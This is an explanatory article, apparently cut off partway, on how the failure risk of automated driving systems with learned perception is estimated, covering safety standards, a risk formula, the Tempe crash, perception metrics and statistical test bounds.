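# How the failure risk of automated driving with learned perception is estimated

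## What is being estimated when a driverless car's safety is assessed?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving a vehicle without human supervision, at least under stated conditions. Robotaxis use an ADS, as do a few private cars that can drive themselves in motorway traffic. Before a company puts an ADS on public roads, its engineers need to estimate how often it will fail and how much harm the failures will do. Regulators and insurers need the same estimate. Nobody can work it out from the design, because an ADS detects what is on the road with software that learned its task from examples, and no document lists everything this software must recognise. The estimate has to come from tests, road mileage, simulation and crash records, which do not all measure the same thing.

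### The system and its limits

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a reference document from the engineers' association SAE, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the human drives. A Level 1 system assists with steering or speed, and a Level 2 system with both, while the human watches the road. A Level 3 system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system needs no such person within the conditions its makers specified, and a Level 5 system would need none anywhere. Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems (ADS). The level describes the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a country road and at Level 3 on a motorway.

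The operational design domain (ODD) of an ADS is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, whose ODD is limited to motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A failure rate is always specific to an ODD, and one from motorway jams has little bearing on city junctions at night. The boundary of the ODD is also a source of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that a human pilot is responsible for keeping an aircraft out of extreme weather, whereas a driverless vehicle must enforce its own limits, even when conditions change at short notice.

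Inside the vehicle, data pass through a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) deliver raw signals. Perception turns these signals into a description of the surroundings, typically a list of objects with the class, position and orientation of each. Prediction estimates where the objects will go in the next few seconds, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering and braking. Some designs divide these tasks differently. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) uses three modules, with no separate one for prediction. In any design, the planner works from the description it receives, so if a cyclist is missing from that description, the plan doesn't account for the cyclist.

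### From a fault to a harm

"Failure" in everyday speech covers several different events, and knowing the rate of one does not give the rate of another.

A component fault occurs when a part stops working as specified, for example because a camera cable is severed. An insufficiency can make the car perform inadequately even when every part works as built. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that drove into the rear half of a long articulated bus it was following. The sensors had detected the rear half, but the tracking software ignored it and followed the front half. Their account mentions no broken part. The international standards body ISO (2022) calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency in its standard ISO 21448. It may be a gap in the specification (nobody provided for an uncommon road sign) or a limit of technical performance (a sensor cannot see far enough). The weakness has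 no effect until the vehicle meets a triggering condition, which is often a combination of circumstances. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on error models for AI-based driving, the triggering condition for a missed object includes the object itself and whatever else kept the system from detecting it, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance.

A hazard is a potential source of harm that the vehicle's behaviour creates. In an example from ISO 21448, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. This does no harm on an empty road, but if a lorry is close behind, it may cause a crash, which may dent a bumper or kill someone.

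The older standard ISO 26262 defines harm as injury to people. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, uses the broader notion of loss, which also covers damage to property and the environment. Some failures also create a risk of harm without causing a crash. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Koopman and Widen note that nobody has definitively traced an injury to these incidents, but delaying a fire engine adds risk that a crash count would not include.

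### ISO 26262 and the rating of hazards

Car makers use ISO 26262 to handle faults in electronics. Engineers take a hazard, place it in a driving situation and grade it on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, the likelihood of being in that situation, runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). Controllability, whether the people involved could still avert the harm, runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). A table converts the three grades into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, which determines how stringent the safety measures must be, or into the label QM (quality management), which means the standard assigns no ASIL. When all three grades are 1 or higher, the result can be found by adding their numbers. S3, E4 and C3 add up to 10, which gives ASIL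 D. A total of 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower is QM.

Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, applied the method for the US road-safety agency NHTSA. One of their hazards was too little steering correction at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, with an inattentive driver and a rigid obstacle beside the road. They rated the severity of the crash S3, exposure to the situation E4 (more than 10% of operating time) and controllability C3, which together give ASIL D. If an attentive driver had made the event simply controllable (C1), the rating would have been ASIL B. They found no clear guidance on controllability for Levels 4 and 5, since such a vehicle may have no steering wheel, and they assigned C3 throughout. That is prudent, but it means the controllability scale no longer distinguishes between hazards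 at those levels.

The larger difficulty is that ISO 26262 assumes the specified function is itself safe. The standard relies on engineers comparing a system, such as a brake controller, with its specification and removing each departure they find. Werling and colleagues use potholes as an example. If the system's definition includes no requirement about bad road surfaces, an analysis under the standard will never treat driving too fast over potholes as a malfunction.

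Learned perception makes the problem harder because even a clear requirement does not solve it. Suppose that the system must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres, with an error of at most 1 metre along the road. Werling and colleagues hold that no current perception system can meet this requirement with certainty. Intensive testing will always find violations, and better software makes them rarer but does not eliminate them. Aslam and colleagues trace the problem to the specification, because engineers can state the goal of recognising pedestrians, but nobody knows how to translate it into rules about pixels for every posture and visual condition. A method that requires engineers to resolve every error they find, except random hardware failures, is poorly suited to a component with a small, permanent error rate.

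Up to Level 2, a human driver can compensate for such failures. Designers can cap the steering force of a lane-keeping system so that the driver can always overrule it, and then show in road tests that the milder failures stay below a set rate. In an example from Werling and colleagues, that rate is one in 1,000 hours. A driverless car has nobody on hand to correct a failure that occurs every 1,000 hours.

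An ASIL is also a grade for a single hazard. Koopman and Widen observe that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require anyone to add up the risk of the whole vehicle, and that many individually tolerable hazards may add up to an intolerable total risk.

### ISO 21448 and the four scenario areas

ISO 21448 covers the insufficiencies that ISO 26262 leaves out, including those of AI-based algorithms. It concerns the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built. The unit of analysis is the scenario, a short stretch of driving described by the road, the road users, their movements and the conditions. Every relevant scenario falls into one of four areas, depending on whether the developers know of it and whether it causes hazardous behaviour.

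| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) describes how developers deal with areas 2 and 3. They evaluate the risk in area 2 explicitly and reduce it by changing the system. They cannot list the scenarios in area 3, so they must show by statistical testing that the remaining risk there is low enough. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk, because a thousand scenarios that a car meets once in a century can matter less than one that it meets every day.

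Koopman and Widen object that the standard still presumes specifications complete enough to make the vehicle safe before deployment. Werling and colleagues complain that, from Level 3 upwards, it calls for developers to break down a risk limit for the whole vehicle into performance targets for components, but gives only vague guidance on how to do so. Sorting scenarios into hazardous and not hazardous is also too coarse for learned perception. A car may handle the same pedestrian crossing correctly 9,999 times and fail to detect the person the next time. Labelling that scenario hazardous is correct but not very informative, because an engineer needs to know how often the scenario arises, how often the car fails in it and how much harm the failure causes.

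### The risk formula

Multiplied together and added up, those quantities give the expected cost of failures:

> expected cost per mile = sum over all scenarios of (exposure × probability of a harmful failure in that scenario × average cost of that failure)

Exposure here means encounters per mile, the probability applies to one encounter, and the cost may be money or another measure of harm. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) likewise integrates exposure, crash probability and consequences over all scenarios in the ODD. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for AI systems in general, splits the probability term into the probability of a failure and the probability that the failure leads to harm once the safeguards have acted. The split is useful because many perception errors have no consequences. The sum leaves out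 harm that does not result from an ADS failure. For example, a crash in which a speeding driver hits a stationary robotaxi would appear in the crash record but not in this sum.

Two scenarios are enough to show how the formula behaves. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Scenario (invented) | Exposure per mile | Probability of harmful failure per encounter | Average cost in dollars | Harmful failures | Expected cost per mile |
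|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes in slow traffic | 2 | 1 in 2 million | 5,000 | 1 per million miles | 0.5 cents |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 million | 1 per 200 million miles | 2 cents |

The total cost is 2.5 cents per mile. Bumps in slow traffic make up 99.5% of the harmful failures but only a fifth of the cost. A test fleet that drove 10 million miles would have, on average, ten bumps and 0.05 pedestrian crashes. It would most likely record no pedestrian crash, in which case a cost estimate based only on its record would be about 0.5 cents per mile, a fifth of the true figure.

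Of the three terms, exposure is the easiest to measure, at least for common scenarios, because manufacturers can count encounters in data from vehicles on the road. However, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, warns that data from human drivers may not reflect what automated vehicles encounter, since automated vehicles may drive differently. For instance, a car that keeps a longer gap may lead more drivers to cut in. Rare scenarios also need far more data. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) describes a case study by de Gelder and colleagues in which exposure came from experienced drivers on a prescribed route, which would hardly be enough for an event that occurs once in 20,000 miles. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) allows exposure to be either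 a rate of occurrence or a share of driving time, but a share of time must be converted before it is multiplied by a probability per encounter. The sum omits scenarios in area 3 until somebody discovers them.

Exposure and failure probability also tend to rise together, and ISO 21448 requires developers to account for this dependence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the miles are driven at night. Pedestrians step out once per 100,000 miles by day and nine times per 100,000 miles at night, and the system fails in 0.2 of every 10,000 encounters by day and 1.8 of every 10,000 at night. The plain averages are the same as in the table, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 10,000, and multiplying them gives one crash per 200 million miles. Calculating the crash rates for day and night separately and then averaging them gives one crash per 122 million miles, which raises the cost from 2 cents per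 mile to 3.3.

The average harm depends heavily on the few worst outcomes and on what the vehicle does after the first impact. Koopman and Widen describe a pedestrian whom another vehicle threw into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, struck the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging them underneath. A model that ended at the first impact would have underestimated the harm.

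The probability of a harmful failure is the hardest term to estimate because it is small, varies with conditions that nobody has fully listed, and can change with a software update. Werling and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty that bear on it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance events, such as a pedestrian stepping out on a given trip, which more data will not make less likely. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, such as not knowing whether the system fails in one such encounter in 10,000 or one in 3,000. For this reason, an acceptance criterion, the level of risk that a system must stay below before release, usually comes with a required confidence. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) formulates the criterion as expected harm per distance or time below a limit, at a stated level of confidence.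 *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) still calls the quantitative demonstration of sufficient safety an open research challenge. In its worked example, errors of perception and planning had an important influence on the accident rate, while some parameters had only minor effects.

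## How do errors in learned perception turn into crashes?

A perception error can cause a crash only if it gets through prediction, planning and control and changes how the car moves. The probability of a harmful failure therefore depends on the whole vehicle as well as on how often perception is wrong.

### The kinds of error

*PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) sorts perception errors into four groups: missed and false detections, wrong classes, wrong measurements of, for example, position or size, and errors that develop over time, such as losing track of an object. The table splits these groups further and also includes delay.

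| Error | Effect on prediction and planning | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The planner treats an occupied stretch of road as free | Drive on without braking |
| False object | The planner avoids an obstacle that does not exist | Brake or swerve for nothing |
| Wrong class | Prediction assumes the wrong behaviour, e.g. that a pedestrian is a parked car | Yield too late |
| Wrong position | The gap seems larger or smaller than it is, or the object seems to be in another lane | Brake late or pass too close |
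| Wrong speed | The object's present position is right but its predicted position is wrong | Pull out in front of a fast car |
| Broken tracking | The object has no past positions from which to work out its movement | Treat a moving object as stationary |
| Delay | The planner works from a correct description of an earlier moment | Start the right manoeuvre too late |

The danger of a perception error depends on its type and direction as well as its size. A system that places the car ahead 3 metres too near brakes a little early, but the same error in the other direction makes it brake late. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) identifies missed objects and overestimated distances as the errors that are typically critical. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that misclassifying an obstacle on the road is not critical if the car stops for it or avoids it anyway.

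False detections can also lead to a crash, as in the earlier example of a car that brakes for a road sign with a lorry close behind. They can add risk indirectly too, because engineers who want fewer false alarms may make the system slower to brake, including for real pedestrians.

### A worked encounter with a pedestrian

Suppose that a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a pedestrian steps into its lane 50 metres ahead and stops there. The car needs 0.3 seconds between detecting the pedestrian and braking, and its brakes can manage at most 9 m/s² on dry asphalt. The deceleration it needs follows from a formula used by Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*. For an object that is not moving along the road, it reduces to

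> deceleration = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

where v is the car's speed, R the distance at detection and t the reaction time. The table shows what happens if perception misses the pedestrian for a while.

| Pedestrian missed for | Distance at detection | Deceleration needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 m | 2.1 m/s² | Gentle stop |
| 1 s | 36 m | 3.0 m/s² | Firm stop |
| 2 s | 22 m | 5.3 m/s² | Hard stop |
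| 2.5 s | 15 m | 8.7 m/s² | Emergency stop, just in time |
| 3 s | 8 m | 23 m/s² | Collision at 39 km/h |

A detector that processes ten images per second could miss this pedestrian in twenty images in a row, or for two seconds, and the only consequence would be an uncomfortable stop. After two and a half seconds, the car has almost no margin left, and missing the pedestrian for another half second leads to a collision at 39 km/h.

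Small changes in the situation make a large difference to the outcome. At 30 km/h, a car that failed to detect the pedestrian for three seconds would still have 25 metres left and could stop by braking gently at 1.5 m/s². If the pedestrian stayed on the pavement, the car could fail to detect them at all without causing harm. But if the pedestrian stepped out only 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, missing them in a single image, for a tenth of a second, would turn a successful emergency stop into a collision at 17 km/h. Most errors are harmless because they concern objects that are far away or out of the car's path, or because they end while the car still has room to stop.

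### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental ADS, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software had interpreted the pedestrian.

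| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
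| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar detected the pedestrian early enough, at about 107 metres, but the software then had trouble predicting her path. It predicted paths by combining an object's earlier positions with a typical goal for its class. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the earlier positions, so it had no record that she was moving sideways. It treated an object of class "other" as stationary and generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane, so neither assumption produced a path across the road. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. If it had done so throughout, it might have predicted a crossing path from her observed speed, although its designers had not given pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing.

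According to the formula above, the car could have stopped with a deceleration of about 3 m/s² when it was 74 metres from the point of impact, 3.9 seconds before the crash. By the time the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have needed about 11 m/s², which is more than the 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², that the Tempe police gave as its braking ability on that road.

The car could still have slowed down, but Uber's design prevented it. The software was limited to braking at 7 m/s². If avoiding a collision required more, it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It did not alert her at that point. Uber told the investigators it had introduced this pause because of concerns about false alarms. After the pause, the software was allowed to brake hard only if this would still prevent the collision.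 Otherwise it sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² from 0.9 seconds before impact would have reduced this to roughly 27 mph, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force.

Two other safeguards were missing. Uber disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to the encounter with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them, often by slowing enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Uber had also reduced the crew from two operators to one. The remaining operator was streaming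 a television show, according to her phone records, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and respond.

Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, allows for jaywalking, and brakes immediately even if braking can only reduce the severity of the impact. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

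This encounter would have passed a test of detection alone, since the sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Several of Uber's changes concerned what the software did after detection. The same sequence of misclassifications can be fatal under one set of prediction and braking rules and harmless under another, so a failure probability estimated for one version of the software does not apply to a version with different rules.

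### Metrics that weight errors by their effect on driving

Developers usually score object detectors with mean average precision, which summarises missed and false detections over a test set regardless of their consequences. In an example from Kaul and colleagues, missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers the score as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

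An early alternative came from Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. They trained a neural network to plan a car's path from a map and a list of objects, using about 1.2 million trajectories from nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. For each moment over roughly the next four seconds, this planner gives a probability for every place where the car might be. The metric, called PKL, compares two of these plans:

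> PKL = sum over future moments of D(plan from the true objects ‖ plan from the detected objects)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the detector is perfect, the two plans are identical and the PKL is zero. Overlooking a distant parked car barely changes the plan. In the scene where the detector's PKL was highest, a falsely detected object just in front of the car made a truck ahead seem to be moving backwards, and the planner stopped instead of driving on.

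To check the metric against human judgement, Philion and colleagues chose 75 scenes in which PKL and nuScenes' hand-designed score differed on which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. They collected 730 responses from online workers, and 79% agreed with PKL. This is some evidence that the metric captures what people regard as dangerous, but it is not direct evidence about crashes. Comments from the workers also suggested that some had not fully understood the task.

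A more basic limitation of PKL as a measure of risk is that it measures how much the plan changes, not how dangerous the change is. A false detection that stops the car on an empty road can produce a bad score even though nobody is at risk. The score also depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that scores from such metrics are comparable only if they come from the same planner. A company can still use them to choose between two detectors for one vehicle, but an outsider cannot use them to compare companies with different planners.

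Newer metrics rely more on geometry and physics. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* proposes a version of average precision that counts only objects relevant to planning. The metric measures position errors at an object's corners instead of its centre because planning depends on clearance. However, it leaves out occluded objects, such as a pedestrian about to emerge from behind a parked van. *EPSM* (2025) scores object detection and lane detection together because errors in the two tasks can interact. For example, a misplaced lane marking can make a car in the next lane appear to be in the way.

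Kaul and colleagues measure each perception error by the braking or steering needed to avoid a collision. For a missed object, they take the highest deceleration the car would have needed during the miss (the third column of the pedestrian table). For a false object, they multiply the average braking it would require by its duration, which gives the speed the car would lose needlessly. In one recording, a false object about 20 metres ahead persisted for 19 seconds. The braking required never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the total loss of speed would have been 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h. A third metric gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer around an object.

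On the public datasets nuScenes and Argoverse 2, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. This fits the worked encounter, but the percentages depend on the thresholds and are not crash probabilities. The calculation also uses recorded drives, in which the car's movement does not depend on what the detector reports. In one example, a detector missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, yet the braking demand peaked at only 2.4 m/s² because the recorded car slowed down and stopped with the vehicle ahead. A car relying on that detector might not have slowed down. Kaul and colleagues recommend their metrics for finding and ranking errors, but say they do not replace tests in which the car reacts to its own perception.

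### Perception error models

In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what it perceives next. Running the full perception system in such a test requires simulated camera images and lidar signals, which take a lot of computing power and may not be realistic enough. A perception error model removes the need for these simulated signals. It takes the true list of objects from the simulator, adds errors like those the real system makes, and passes the altered list to the planner. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed the idea, and Piazzoni and colleagues later showed how to fit such a model to data.

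The model uses each object's distance, its direction and how much of it is visible. It divides the area around the car into 30-degree sectors and rings 10 metres wide, with four levels of visibility for each cell. Each combination of sector, ring and visibility level has its own seven parameters. Two are the probabilities of detecting an object, one for objects detected in the last time step and one for objects missed in it. The other five describe the average, spread and correlation of the errors in distance and direction, which the model assumes follow a normal distribution.

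The detection parameters matter because they determine how long a miss lasts. Suppose two hypothetical detectors each process ten images per second and find a pedestrian in 90% of them. If the first detector's misses are independent, the chance that a miss, once begun, lasts for at least 25 images is 0.1²⁴, or practically zero. If the second has a 90% chance of missing the pedestrian again in the image after a miss, that chance is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. Those 25 images span 2.5 seconds, and missing the pedestrian for that long used up nearly the whole margin in the worked encounter, so the two detectors would have very different crash rates despite having the same detection rate.

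To fit the model, Piazzoni and colleagues ran the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on the nuScenes recordings. They matched its output to hand-labelled objects up to 10 metres away from the detected positions and estimated the parameters from the differences. Where a cell had little data, they pulled its estimates towards those of neighbouring cells. They did this for three sensor setups: a front camera alone, lidar alone, and camera, lidar and radar together.

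Piazzoni and colleagues then tested each model in a driving simulator, with Apollo controlling the car, and ran three scenarios 500 times each. In the first, a pedestrian walked out in front of the car. With the camera model, the car came within 1 metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of runs, a distance they consider as severe as a collision. This never happened with the other two models. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did, but its large position errors kept Apollo from recognising that a collision was coming. In the second scenario, the car approached a slower vehicle, and the camera model led to similarly close approaches in 61.6% of runs. The third scenario combined both hazards, and the figure was 59.0%. The other two models again led to no such close approaches.

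These percentages describe one old version of Apollo with one set of sensors, and even with no close approaches in 500 runs, the true rate could be a few per thousand. The nuScenes dataset has only 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, about five and a half hours of driving, labeled twice per second. Errors that occur once in a thousand hours are unlikely to appear in it, and a normal distribution fitted to everyday errors may underestimate how often very large ones occur. The fitted model also starts from real objects, so it produces no false ones. Because it does not simulate wrong classes either, it could not have reproduced the sequence in Tempe.

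Perception error models are also difficult to validate. A model is good enough if the car behaves with it as it would with the real perception system. Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that properly checking a model fitted to real data would require physical tests, and that comparing the distribution of errors is easier but less convincing.

### Two recent experiments

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), who work at or with the US standards institute NIST, tested whether image-recognition models detect a stop sign early enough for a car to stop. They simulated a car approaching the sign at 30 mph and varied the fog, rain, cloud, position of the sun, and objects blocking or altering the sign. They ran 972 scenarios, then 1,056 harsher ones. Five models each produced a confidence score for the presence of the sign.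 The average score had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, the stopping distance they had calculated for a dry road and a reaction time of about one second.

Many scenarios passed, but one failed in clear weather with a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign. The average confidence was practically zero at 25.55 metres and exceeded 0.75 only within 13.55 metres. Even with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds instead of one, the same formula gives a stopping distance of 16.5 metres, so a quicker reaction would not have solved the problem. On a rainy night, again with the ambulance, confidence rose to 0.68, dropped to 0.55 and then reached 0.75 at about 12.55 metres. Comparing that distance with the limit for dry asphalt is lenient, because Vassilev and colleagues calculate a stopping distance of 50.72 metres for a wet road.

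The experiment shows how an ordinary obstruction can use up the braking margin, but it does not measure how often a robotaxi would run a stop sign. The models were trained on a general collection of photographs and used only camera images, whereas a robotaxi can also use maps and other sensors. The test also did not include a planner.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tested perception together with the control of the car. They simulated a cruise-control system that uses camera images to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead and the car's position in its lane, and they collected 45 scenarios in which the system became unsafe. They then added a correction between perception and control. For each estimate, a neural network trained on earlier errors works out a range of situations that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the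 most dangerous one. With this correction, 33 of the 45 scenarios (73%) remained safe, and the drives took only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to cases in which the range did not include the true situation. Because they selected scenarios that had already gone wrong, the 73% does not measure a reduction in the overall crash rate. The result does show that a car can remain safe despite considerable perception error if its controller allows for that error.

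### What changes with end-to-end driving

Almost all of these methods need a list of objects. An end-to-end system learns to turn sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands, and it may not produce such a list. Without one, evaluators cannot count missed pedestrians or insert errors from a perception error model. They also cannot apply PKL directly, because it requires a planner that accepts the true objects in place of the detected ones.

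Separate stages also make it easier to argue that a system is safe. Miao and colleagues start from a controller that is safe when perception is perfect, then ask how much perception error it can tolerate. Engineers cannot divide an end-to-end system this way. Some end-to-end designs may still report objects as a side output, but a correct report would not prove that the system used it to choose its path.

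Testers can still hide part of a pedestrian in the simulated images, or add fog, and measure how much later the car brakes. The same calculation applies to the pedestrian encounter, with the start of braking replacing the moment of detection. These tests need realistic sensor data, which perception error models were meant to make unnecessary. How far one can trust such simulations is a separate problem.

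Crashes are also harder to explain with an end-to-end system. In Tempe, the investigators traced the failure to a specific rule that discarded an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and Uber could replace that rule. An end-to-end system might never have had such a rule. But if it had failed to brake for the same pedestrian, the investigators might have had only the sensor recordings and driving commands to work with, and Uber could have retrained the system without knowing whether this had removed the cause.

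## Can the reliability of a learned perception system be measured on its own?

Developers can test a perception system without putting it in a car. They run it on recorded sensor data in which people have marked every object it should detect, and they count what it misses. This works well for failures that occur once in a hundred or once in a thousand encounters, but the failures that matter for safety have to be much rarer. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which has co-authors from the driving-technology company Mobileye, sets a goal of no more than one collision in 1 million to 10 million hours of driving. Perception can fail more often than that and still meet the goal, because many of its errors do not lead to a collision, but the reliability it needs is still far beyond what an ordinary test set can demonstrate.

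### What a labelled test set can show

Suppose that a test set contains n independent encounters with pedestrians and the detector misses none of them. Its true miss rate p may still be above zero. The chance of getting through n encounters without a miss is

> (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−p × n)

and it drops to 5% when p × n reaches 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean result would have had a chance of less than 5%. This makes 3/n a 95% confidence bound, a limit computed by a method that holds for the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The bound rises if the detector does miss someone.

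| Encounters in the test | Bound with no misses | Bound with 1 miss | Bound with 10 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 59 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 5,900 |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 2.1 million | 1 in 590,000 |

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates how many labelled images it would take to prove perception safe enough, with deaths on German roads as the benchmark. Its most favourable case assumes that human drivers cause one death per 250 million kilometres, that the automated car has to be ten times as safe, that perception may account for half of the remaining risk, and that one image per 10 metres is enough. The test would then need 1.5 trillion images. At five minutes of minimum-wage work per image, labelling them would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of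 Germany's economic output in 2019. The total includes images of empty road, because leaving them out would mean assuming without proof that such situations are harmless. A test restricted to encounters with road users would be much smaller, but it would depend on that assumption.

A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior distribution for the error rate and updates it with the test results. In *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) calculated that a target of one safety-relevant error in 10 million hours requires 19.2 million error-free hours. The 3/n rule gives 30 million, and the difference comes entirely from their choice of prior.

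The Bayesian result is also the probability that the sensor meets the target, which a 95% confidence bound is easily mistaken for. In an example from Berk and colleagues, only 20% of the systems under test meet the target, and each of those has a 50% chance of passing the test. If the other 80% fall just short of the target and each have a 5% chance of passing, almost 30% of the released systems will not meet it.

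Both calculations require the encounters in the test to be a representative sample of those in use. Testing mostly on difficult scenes will make the detector look worse than it is, while testing mostly on sunny afternoons will make it look better.

The labels have to be correct too. Suppose the people marking the images overlook one pedestrian in 1,000, mostly those who are hard to see. If the detector overlooks the same pedestrians, the test records no error, so it cannot support a claim of one miss in 100,000. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tried to estimate reliability without labels by comparing redundant sensors. On data from Waymo, the method could closely estimate each sensor's reliability, but the estimates were not robust to the choice of parameters.

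Finally, a reliability measurement holds only if the world stays as it was when the developers recorded the data. A test set recorded before electric scooters became common contains little or no evidence about people riding them.

### From frames to encounters

The 3/n rule also requires independent trials with a constant failure rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* points out that the worked example in ISO 21448 makes the same assumptions, because it models hazardous events with a Poisson distribution. Berk and colleagues argue that neither assumption holds for a sensor's measurement cycles, because the error rate changes with the weather and an error in one cycle makes an error in the next more likely.

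Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 1% of all frames (single images). If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses a pedestrian in ten frames in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which will never happen in practice. If it finds a given pedestrian either in all ten frames or in none, the probability is 1%. Most detectors will fall between these two cases. If the probability that a miss is followed by another is q, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.01 × q⁹.

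| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Probability of missing all ten frames |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent misses) | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 50% | 1 in 51,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 260 |
| 100% (misses coincide) | 1 in 100 |

The frame-level miss rate is 1% in every row, so developers have to measure runs of consecutive misses directly. Berk and colleagues define separate rates for runs of at least one error, at least two, at least three and so on. Each rate equals the previous one multiplied by the probability that the run continues. An analyst can then choose the run length that would affect the car, but longer runs are rarer and take more data to measure.

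Counting encounters instead of frames also reduces the number of trials in a test set. A million frames that show 1,000 different pedestrians amount to about 1,000 trials. Even if the detector finds all of these pedestrians in time, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 1,000 encounters, rather than 3 in a million frames.

### Weighting the results by situation

A test set rarely contains the same mix of situations as the road. If developers know the operational profile, the frequency distribution of the situations that the system meets in use, they can correct for this:

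> miss rate in use = sum over all situations of (share of encounters in use × miss rate in that situation)

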